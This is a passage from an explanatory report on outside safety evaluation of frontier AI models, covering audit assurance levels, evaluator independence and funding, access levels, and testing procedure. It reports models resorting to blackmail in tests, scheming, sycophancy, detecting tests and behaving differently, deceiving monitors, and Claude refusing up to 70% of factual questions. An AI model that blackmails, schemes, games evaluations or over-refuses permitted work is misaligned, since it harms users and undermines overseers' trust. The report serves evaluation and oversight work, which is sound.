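| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, reruns of some internal tests, interviews with staff | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
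| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and records, continuous monitoring | Deception sophisticated enough to compromise the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report having reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor is likely to catch a company that publishes only its favourable results. The auditor still assumes at this level that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Auditors largely drop that assumption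 at AAL-3 and drop it entirely at AAL-4.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was already achievable, and they counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among its first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

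The cost estimates are loose, but they suggest that money is not the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the Illinois law's $500 million threshold. A company is more likely to stop at AAL-1 because qualified auditors are scarce or because it is reluctant to give them access to its files.

### Why different methods matter more than extra reviewers

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose that a model has 100 serious flaws and the developer's staff find 70 of them. Thirty remain. If an outside team catches half of those, 15 flaws go unnoticed. If the outsiders use the same methods as the staff, they might catch only a tenth of the remainder, or three flaws, and 27 go unnoticed. In general:

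share missed = (1 − share insiders catch) × (1 − share of the remainder outsiders catch)

An outside team's overall success rate can be very misleading because it includes flaws the company's staff have already found. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the staff have found 70. Team A works in its own way and finds 50, of which 15 are new. Team B copies the company's methods and finds 73, including all 70 that the staff found, so only three are new despite its higher success rate.

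Hiring more teams like Team B is a poor substitute for Team A. Even if each new team caught a tenth of the remaining flaws, the developer would need seven of them to do as well as Team A alone. That assumption is generous, because teams using the same methods would mostly find the same flaws.

A real developer can't do this calculation, because it doesn't know how many flaws its model has. The calculation also covers only the search for unknown flaws, so rerunning the developer's own tests is still worthwhile for checking whether it reported the results correctly. But a developer with the budget for a second outside team should generally prioritize different methods over a longer list of past findings.

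### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the public API, with some of the external safety filters relaxed, and published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic relied heavily on an agent, based on a helpful-only version of Claude, that played the user in long simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the results, and Anthropic averaged the scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues found no "egregiously misaligned" model from either company. They judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with drug production or terrorist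 attacks when their instructions encouraged it. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, at worst encouraging a simulated user's delusions. In a separate test of whether models would resort to blackmail, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the test for those two models, so these figures are not comparable with its results for others.

OpenAI tested whether Claude obeyed its instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to get past its safety training, avoided making up facts, and schemed. OpenAI (2025) reports that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. The Claude models also seemed somewhat easier to trick than o3 and o4-mini, particularly when harmful requests asked how people had done something in the past. But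 after reading the transcripts, OpenAI's researchers concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader accounted for most of the gap. OpenAI tested for scheming by running 13 scenarios 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least often, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models, although OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models.

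What the companies learned about their own models is less impressive. OpenAI had already found internally that its reasoning models did best, and the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI did value being tested in areas it had not prioritised, such as whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic describes its gains only in general terms, as new evidence on alignment, robustness and instruction following.

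Each company also warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in a text-only setup built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic could not test o3-pro, which didn't work with its software, or use any test that required reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI switched off web browsing in its factual tests, and reports that models do extremely well on the same questions with browsing on. Both companies used artificial scenarios, which show what a model might do under pressure but not how often it will do so in ordinary use.

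The exercise is therefore weak evidence that a rival finds many unknown flaws, but stronger evidence that unfamiliar models expose faults in the tests. OpenAI's grader tended to mark polite redirections as failures, more often for Claude's answers than for those of OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues report that testing OpenAI's models showed them many ways to improve their own evaluations. But they expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because the logistics are demanding and testers need to know the other company's models well. They suggest that publishing the tests for anyone to use is easier to scale.

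### When insiders know best

There is a good case for giving insiders' judgment more weight than it has in the calculation. Insiders know how they trained the model, which weaknesses they have already fixed and which strange results came from a broken test. Outsiders without that knowledge can spend most of a short engagement finding problems the company already knows about, as Anthropic largely did with OpenAI's models.

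This argument is strongest when outsiders have little time, can use only the public product, or would need equipment that only the developer has. The outsiders who reviewed gpt-oss probably helped more by critiquing OpenAI's method than they would have by running a small imitation of its experiments. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach were also short of time. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

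A developer can reduce duplication by telling outsiders what it already knows. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving people who test safeguards by attacking them a record of known vulnerabilities. But such a record can steer them towards the company's way of thinking. A sensible compromise is to let them work without it for the first few days and then hand it over. If their early findings closely match the record, few flaws may remain, but the developer should first rule out the possibility that both teams are looking in the same places.

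The case for insiders is much weaker when the problem is missing expertise or a conflict of interest. Knowing a model well doesn't give a developer access to classified information or reduce its incentive to launch on schedule. Rediscovering a problem the company already knows about is also useful when the question is whether the company has been honest. If the company disclosed the problem, an outsider who finds it independently gives the public a reason to believe the company's account. The public also needs outsiders to report problems that the company knew about but didn't disclose.

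## Choosing evaluators and keeping them independent

A developer usually chooses, and often pays, the outside evaluators who might report what it failed to disclose. Calling such an evaluator "independent" means little unless the public can check who selected it, who pays it, what other business it has with the developer, who sets its questions, and whether the developer can drop it after an unwelcome finding.

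### The parts of independence

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which worries the experts cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Suppose a developer asks two firms how they would test for biological risk. One wants a helpful-only model and three months, while the other would accept two weeks with the public version. The developer can hire the less demanding firm and truthfully announce an independent test. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that evaluators can't compete by asking for less.

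Payment shouldn't depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues consider that rule too weak on its own. An evaluator that collects its full fee for a harsh report may still lose next year's contract. That loss is more serious if the evaluator relies heavily on one client, and other professions typically treat reliance as a concern when a client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers could hardly stay below either threshold, since even five equal clients would each supply 20%. It would need a higher limit or many other customers.

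Individual evaluators can also have a financial stake, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Excluding them all might leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own. They also want a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors, though a recent employee might still do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

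An evaluator that also advises the developer or sells the developer's products has more to lose than its evaluation fee. It may also have to judge its own work, for instance if it helped design the safeguards it later tests.

Control over which questions an evaluator can investigate is easier to overlook. A contract might let an evaluator publish everything it learns about a chatbot's refusals but not let it examine the agent built on the same model. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should choose their own methods and measures of success, and be able to widen an inquiry if they find something unexpected.

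A developer can also punish an evaluator without breaking any contract, by not offering it early access to the next model. Refusing payment doesn't remove that pressure. METR takes no fee for its assessments, but it made several concessions in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it offered the companies a "silent exit", apparently a way to withdraw without publicity, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and the concessions may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part. But they show how much an evaluator depends on a company's goodwill when nothing obliges the company to cooperate.

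### Who pays

Paid contracts can support a large, permanent staff, and they make scrutiny part of the cost of building a model. But they also give evaluators a reason to please the companies they examine. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC (2026) that evaluators who depend on the big laboratories for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". A fixed term of several years would make it harder for a company to dismiss an evaluator over one unfavorable report, but the evaluator would still depend on the company to renew the contract.

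METR relies mainly on donations. Its August 2026 funding update, listed in METR's *Updates*, reports around $71 million in commitments raised over the previous six months. CNBC reports that METR's contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because commitments may cover several years. METR says its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*.

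This model lets METR publish a harsh report without losing income from the company concerned. But METR also relies on developers for a significant amount of free model access that it would otherwise have to buy, and its donors may have their own interests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses the charge that developers pay it, but not the broader concern about investors and personal ties.

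Government-funded evaluators don't need to please customers or donors. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI has £66 million in annual funding and over 100 technical staff, and that CAISI has substantially fewer resources. But a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome a report that delays an important release. State institutes also need companies to give them access, unless the law gives them a right to it. Funding models can be mixed. METR's funders include UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

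A pooled fund would collect money from the whole industry and use it to pay evaluators, so no single developer could threaten an evaluator's income. If frontier developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, more than METR's entire $71 million. A fund would help much less if each company still picked its own evaluator, because evaluators would still compete for companies' favour. The body that runs the fund should therefore also assign the work. Participation probably has to be compulsory too, or the companies that most need scrutiny could decline to pay.

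Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This might work well for ordinary failures of AI products, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that insurance suits the more uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They think research on alternatives to payment by the audited company is urgent and should make progress by the end of 2026. They do not recommend a specific alternative because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

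### Accenture and Faculty

Anthropic had none of these alternatives ready when it needed an evaluator quickly. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and six days later Anthropic appointed Accenture as the first, with Faculty leading the work. Anthropic said Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would help with the evaluations. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic will also use other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

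Anthropic and Accenture, Faculty's parent company, already did a lot of business together. They run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, writes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty reported that Claude's safeguards were easy to defeat, the finding could damage a product that Accenture uses widely and helps Anthropic sell.

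On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They argued that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that an evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. These conditions allow other fees, so Anthropic could pay Accenture and still meet them. But a joint business group and the largest deployment of Claude Code almost certainly count as significant commercial business.

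Anthropic has been open about part of the problem. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. However, these statements deal with the fee, and the letter's main objection to an evaluator like Accenture would be the rest of the relationship, including the joint business group, which pooled funding would not change.

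Anthropic's later statements make the appointment harder to defend. In October it set four requirements for evaluators, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* summarises as expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. To be independent, an evaluator must own no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but its use of Claude Code looks like operational dependence. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluator firms while they learn how its models operate. If that applies to Faculty, an evaluator with close commercial ties to Anthropic also needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

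There is still a reasonable case for using Accenture. It has the money to train many evaluators, and it could afford to lose Anthropic as a customer more easily than a small specialist could. But it should disclose what it earns from its other work with Anthropic, and keep the people who evaluate Claude separate from those who sell it. Anthropic could also have an evaluator without commercial ties repeat some of Faculty's tests. Hiring several evaluators makes each one less important, but the others can check Faculty's work only if they test some of the same things.

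### The comparison with financial auditing

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator. Evaluators whom a developer appoints and pays are more like financial auditors, who are also paid by the company they examine.

Financial auditing shows why an evaluator's other business with a developer matters. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A harsh audit would have put both fees at risk, and Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design as a consultant. After the scandal, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act reduced such conflicts and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors.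 Auditors still depend on their clients, though, and PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised them for following checklists in ways that could miss larger problems.

Even this imperfect system of financial auditing has advantages that AI evaluators lack. The law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, but most frontier developers are still not required to use an outside evaluator. Accountants have agreed ways of deciding when an error is large enough to matter, whereas there is no consensus on how much a model must change before earlier findings stop being valid. Accounts also cover a period that has ended, while a developer may update its model a few days after it is tested.

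Financial audits are also poor at detecting deliberate fraud, and the public often expects more from them than auditors promise. Copying how accountants audit would improve on the present arrangements, but it wouldn't protect the public from a developer determined to deceive its evaluator.

### Finding people who can do the work

An independent evaluator that lacks the necessary skills may be worse than none, because its approval could reassure people without good reason. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Some tests for nuclear risk also require security clearance. Few organisations can cover all of this, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. For example, a large professional services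 firm might manage the work while a group like SecureBio tests for biological risk.

Evaluators must also be able to protect secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. As evaluators gain access to unreleased models, they will become more attractive targets, and a small nonprofit can't easily match a major laboratory's spending on security.

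The supply of qualified people is small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. They put Apollo Research at roughly 15 to 20 staff and METR at 21 to 50. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the field isn't short of talent, because these groups, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise. It argues that the field instead lacks a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation.

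Demand would help the evaluation market grow. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a commercial evaluator that tests models on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. The market for product safety testing also grew once regulators and retailers demanded it, but its large laboratories developed their methods over decades. An experienced accountant or security tester would still need training to recognise a model that behaves well only because it has detected a test. Some evaluators may also refuse the riskiest work because they fear that a developer will sue them over a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose limited legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practice.

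Accreditation could help buyers distinguish qualified evaluators from opportunists. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme in which individuals would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add specialties such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls. While the profession grows, people without accreditation, such as university biologists, could still do limited technical work. Academics and graduate students could take extra training and work as auditors part-time.

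Accrediting evaluators does little good if nobody checks their work afterwards. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could fine evaluators or withdraw their accreditation. It might give a second team the same access and have them repeat an audit, which would catch careless work much better than reading the finished report. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI development and auditing, to keep the industry from controlling it.

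So far, only parts of such a system exist. California has created a registry of AI auditors, and several evaluators, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum's first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on results, but following it is voluntary.

### Judging an appointment

The checklist below can be used for any evaluator. The last column applies it to METR's work inside Anthropic, which began in October 2026.

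| Question | A good answer | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected it? | A regulator or another body outside the company | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | A source the developer can't cut off | METR's donors; Anthropic has provided free model access for its work |
| What other ties does it have? | No significant business or shares, and full disclosure of the rest | No payment from AI companies; critics point to ties with Anthropic's investors and staff |
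| Who sets the questions? | The evaluator, with freedom to widen the inquiry | METR controls its methods and criteria, according to Anthropic |
| What happens after an unwelcome finding? | The evaluator keeps its access and can publish | Anthropic cannot veto publication, but the arrangement is voluntary |
| Is it competent and secure? | A record in the relevant risk and proper protection of secrets | Long experience with autonomous agents; two security incidents in 2026 |
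| Does it have enough people? | Enough to examine everything its conclusions cover | Six |

METR is strongest on financial independence and expertise. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work. METR's experience is mainly in loss of control and AI agents, so its appointment is little evidence of how well Anthropic has handled biological risk.

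The more serious weaknesses are Anthropic's power over the appointment and the size of the team. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose no fee, but it would lose access to the company's internal work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He compared them unfavourably with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. His criticism is fair if anyone presents METR's work as an audit of the whole company, but six specialists can investigate a few well-chosen questions thoroughly. A clean report would be reassuring only about the parts of Anthropic they had time to examine.

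## Deciding how much access to give

Even a skilled and independent evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion if it tests the wrong version of a model or runs out of time. Deeper access makes findings more reliable, but it also exposes secrets and takes up the developer's staff time. A developer should first decide what question it wants answered, then work out what access is needed to answer it.

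### What a developer can give

Access consists of many separate permissions, and an evaluator may have plenty of one kind and none of another:

- Model version. The evaluator may get the final model, a helpful-only version or checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. Findings about a checkpoint may not hold for the model that the company releases.
- Safeguards. The developer can switch off its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, or leave them on.
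- Visible reasoning. The chain of thought can help show whether a model couldn't answer or chose not to.
- Fine-tuning. Further training can bring back abilities that safety training only suppressed.
- Internals. Activations are the values that a model computes as it processes a prompt. Gradients show how a small change would affect the output, so an evaluator can search for weaknesses systematically. Log-probabilities show how likely the model considered each possible next word.
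- Documents. These include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), descriptions of the training data and the results of internal tests.
- Staff. Engineers can explain strange results and repair broken test software.
- Computing budget. This limits how many attempts the evaluator can make and how long the model can work on each task.
- Time. An evaluator with a few days will mostly reuse existing tests.

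Evaluators describe levels of access with three terms from software testing. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, and white-box access gives them all of it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and data. They argue that black-box tests miss rare failures and can't separate the model from the filters around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself and carries fewer risks than deeper access. These positions are compatible, since black-box access is well suited to checking whether the public product blocks a request, but not to finding out what the model could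 do for someone who got past the block.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups these permissions into three access levels (ALs). The ALs describe only what the evaluator receives, unlike Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels (AALs).

| | AL1, black-box | AL2 adds, grey-box | AL3 adds, white-box |
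|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoints and helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; log-probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt; topics in the training data; how the safeguards work and perform; the company's assertions about its own tests | Tool configurations and settings; detailed methods of the company's tests | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
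| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor update or low-risk model | Significant jump in capabilities | Very large jump, where the release decision depends on the result |

Even AL1 provides more access than evaluators have had in some real tests, since outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" of frontier developers. Companies have provided parts of it, though not necessarily together. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI details of their safeguards. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Even METR's employee-level access at Anthropic excludes the model's architecture.

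The levels are a useful shorthand, but they leave out staff and computing budget. A developer could grant AL3 and still allow too few attempts for a reliable result. Researchers also use the terms differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put most of it under grey-box. An evaluator's report should therefore list the permissions granted as well as any label.

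### What the EU Code means by adequate access

Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code of Practice requires "adequate access" for the people who evaluate a model, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside evaluators. This includes, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also get relevant information, enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations, though Charnock and colleagues sometimes treat this as a fixed requirement.

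A lot depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods.

The match is a reasonable description of the industry in January 2026, but AL1 may not be enough for a developer to comply with the Code. The Code defines best practice by what developers accept among themselves, so if they all gave evaluators very little access, that could become best practice. Other parts of the Code point towards AL2. Outside evaluators must follow all of Appendix 3, which calls for "at least" state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as one way to achieve it. An evaluator would struggle to meet that standard at AL1, which doesn't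 include fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues also caution that following best practice may not be enough.

### How limited access misleads evaluators

A false negative occurs when a test misses a dangerous ability. The simplest cause is mistaking a refusal for ignorance. If the evaluator can't switch off the filters or read the model's reasoning, it may record that the model couldn't answer a question when a filter actually blocked a correct answer.

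The evaluator may also be testing a worse copy of the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, warns that a hosting provider can degrade a model by compressing it to save computing power or by setting up the software incorrectly. The network recommends that evaluators compare early results with the developer's scores and investigate large differences, so they need access to those scores.

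Too few attempts can hide an ability as well. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that an evaluator never sees the answer is:

chance of missing it = (1 − 0.001)^(number of attempts)

If a model gives a harmful answer an average of once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator has a 74% chance of never seeing it in 300 attempts and a 5% chance of never seeing it in 3,000. A small computing budget or a strict limit on requests can therefore be enough to produce a reassuring result, even though a malicious user who keeps trying will eventually get the answer. Log-probabilities reduce this problem because the evaluator can use them to estimate how likely certain answers are without waiting for them to appear.

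Some abilities stay hidden however many times an evaluator prompts the model. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Its chain of thought sometimes shows this, but the model may have detected the test even if its chain of thought never mentions it.

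False positives, in which the evaluator overestimates the danger, are probably less common because a model can't easily demonstrate a skill it lacks. It can still appear to have the skill if the test questions were in its training data, or if it looked up the answers online or found a loophole in the scoring. Access to that data and to full transcripts helps evaluators catch these errors. Evaluators can also exaggerate a risk if they test a helpful-only model and report the result as though the public could use that version.

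### One biological question at three levels

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can give a novice much more help with a biological weapon than a web search would. If the evaluator has only the public version, it will mostly see refusals. Getting no dangerous help would show that its own attempts failed to defeat the safeguards, but it would reveal almost nothing about what the model could do without them.

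At AL1, the evaluator can question a helpful-only version with the filters off and read its reasoning. Biologists could play novices who are stuck at different stages, then judge whether the model's advice would get a novice further. A negative result would show that this version, prompted in these ways, did not provide serious help. That is fairly good evidence about how much help a malicious user could get by bypassing the safeguards and asking skilfully. It wouldn't cover someone who trains the model further, and it assumes that the model answered as well as it could.

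At AL2, the evaluator could train the model on examples of ordinary laboratory troubleshooting and repeat the test. When the model gave a wrong answer, log-probabilities could show whether it had nearly chosen the right one. If the model still failed, the evaluator could also report that modest extra training had not brought out the ability. A developer needs at least this result if customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights. Even so, a group with more money and better examples might be able to bring out the ability.

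At AL3, the evaluator could also look for the knowledge itself. Details of the training data would show what dangerous material the developer tried to remove and how much remained. Activations might reveal whether the model internally distinguishes good advice from bad, even when its answers do not. Casper and colleagues describe a similar approach to testing for flattery. If a model's internals don't represent whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence than sample conversations that it won't pander to the user's politics. For the biological question, a negative result at AL3 would mean that the model's answers, its response to training and its internals all suggested that it lacked the knowledge. This would be the strongest of the three results but not proof, because the methods for reading a model's internals are still unreliable.

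Establishing how real novices would perform requires a study comparing people who use the model with people who don't, whatever level of access evaluators have. Such a study depends more on volunteers and time than on access to gradients. However, evaluators may need very little access to get a positive result. If biologists confirm at AL1 that the model gives serious help, the developer knows that the ability exists and can turn to its safeguards.

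### Leaks, theft and staff time

Theft of the weights would be the worst loss, because the thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most evaluators don't need a copy, but keeping the weights on the company's servers doesn't fully protect them. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal measurements could let an outsider reconstruct the weights.

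An evaluator's work can also be dangerous. A record of successful attacks on the safeguards would help a criminal, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. The Code's glossary describes one kind of attacker developers may face as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. The threat of such attacks is a good reason to leave the most sensitive material with the developer.

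A more ordinary worry is that an evaluator with several clients might accidentally pass on trade secrets. But Casper and colleagues point out that developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors, so employees may be a greater risk than evaluators.

Deeper access also takes staff time. Lawyers have to agree on terms, security engineers have to set up accounts, and someone has to answer the evaluator's questions. A longer test can delay a release, or the developer may keep changing the model during the test and release a version substantially different from the one tested.

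### Protecting secrets without cutting access

The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and having them show first that they can protect it. That is sensible as long as "necessary" means necessary to answer the question. Developers have an obvious interest in setting the minimum low, so before refusing a request they should consider safer ways to meet it:

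- Controlled interfaces let an evaluator run white-box tests on the developer's servers without copying the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, and in their comparison it allows every white-box technique except copying. Another option is for the evaluator to build its tests on a mock model and have them run on the real one.
- Secure rooms suit documents and data that are too sensitive to send. Evaluators work on site, sometimes with an escort, and without connecting their own devices. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent, as the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities.
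- Privacy-preserving tools hide the sensitive material while still allowing checks on it. A secure enclave runs a computation in a sealed part of a computer, and a zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a fact about its data without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.
- Vetting reduces the risk from individuals. The Code requires background checks on contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, and its rules on access for outside evaluators preserve that requirement. Accounts that expire automatically limit the damage if someone steals a password.

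Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the evaluator's team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. The evaluator would need a way to test those summaries, for example by checking a random sample against the originals, because a summary can leave out important details.

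Security monitoring can conflict with fair testing. A developer will want to log what evaluators do on its systems, but the Code protects the privacy of their test runs. The two sides should agree on a compromise before work starts. For instance, the developer could record who logged in and which files they opened, while the evaluator keeps the only copy of its prompts and the model's answers.

### Choosing the least access that can answer the question

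A developer and an evaluator can settle most disagreements about access by working through these steps together:

1. Write down the question and the decision that depends on it. Specify whom the test is concerned with and what that person could do to the model. The Code expects evaluators to match the elicitation skills of the relevant malicious actors, so a test for a model with downloadable weights should include fine-tuning.
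2. Draft the negative conclusion that the company hopes to publish, and list the ways it could be wrong. For the biological question, the filters might have blocked good answers, the model might have held back, or further training might bring the ability out.
3. For each possible error, choose the least access that could expose it. Switching off the filters deals with blocked answers, for example, but only fine-tuning can test the effect of further training. If no affordable access would expose an error, narrow the conclusion.
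4. Choose a safeguard for each sensitive item. Refuse the item only if no safeguard reduces the risk enough, and record the reason.
5. Check that the time and computing budget are sufficient to use the access. An evaluator with one week won't read thousands of pages of internal reports, but log-probabilities might let it reach a reliable estimate from fewer attempts.
6. Start with a small trial to find faults in the setup. If the full test then finds serious danger, the evaluator can usually stop asking for deeper access. If it finds none and the release depends on that result, the evaluator should consider moving up a level.

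The evaluator should make the final judgement on whether its access was sufficient. The developer can still refuse to give more access, but the evaluator must then be free to report the refusal and draw a weaker conclusion.

The report should identify the exact model version and who hosted it, and explain which safeguards were on and why. It should also give the settings, the number of attempts, the time allowed and any information the evaluator could not verify. Most importantly, it should list what the evaluator asked for and did not get, and explain how that limits the findings. A statement for the biological example might read:

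> The evaluators spent 20 business days testing a helpful-only version of the model, saved three weeks before release. The developer switched off the filters and let the evaluators read the model's reasoning. The evaluators also asked to fine-tune the model, but the developer refused on security grounds. They found that the model gave novices no serious help, but cannot say whether it would after further training. They did not see the training data or test the released version.

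## Testing a model before release

Even with good access to a model, an evaluator can produce a misleading score. Whether the score misleads readers depends heavily on what the evaluator and the developer agree before testing starts and what they do with the result.

### The procedure

A test that is supposed to inform a release decision should go through these steps:

1. Agree the claim. The two sides write down a statement that the test could prove wrong, such as "without human help, this model cannot take over a well-defended company network". They also agree what result would disprove it and how to score awkward cases, for instance when a model gets the right answer by breaking the rules.
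2. Fix the model version. The developer supplies a named copy that it won't change during the test, and explains how it differs from the version it plans to release.
3. Elicit the model's capabilities. The evaluator uses practice tasks to find the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out its best performance.
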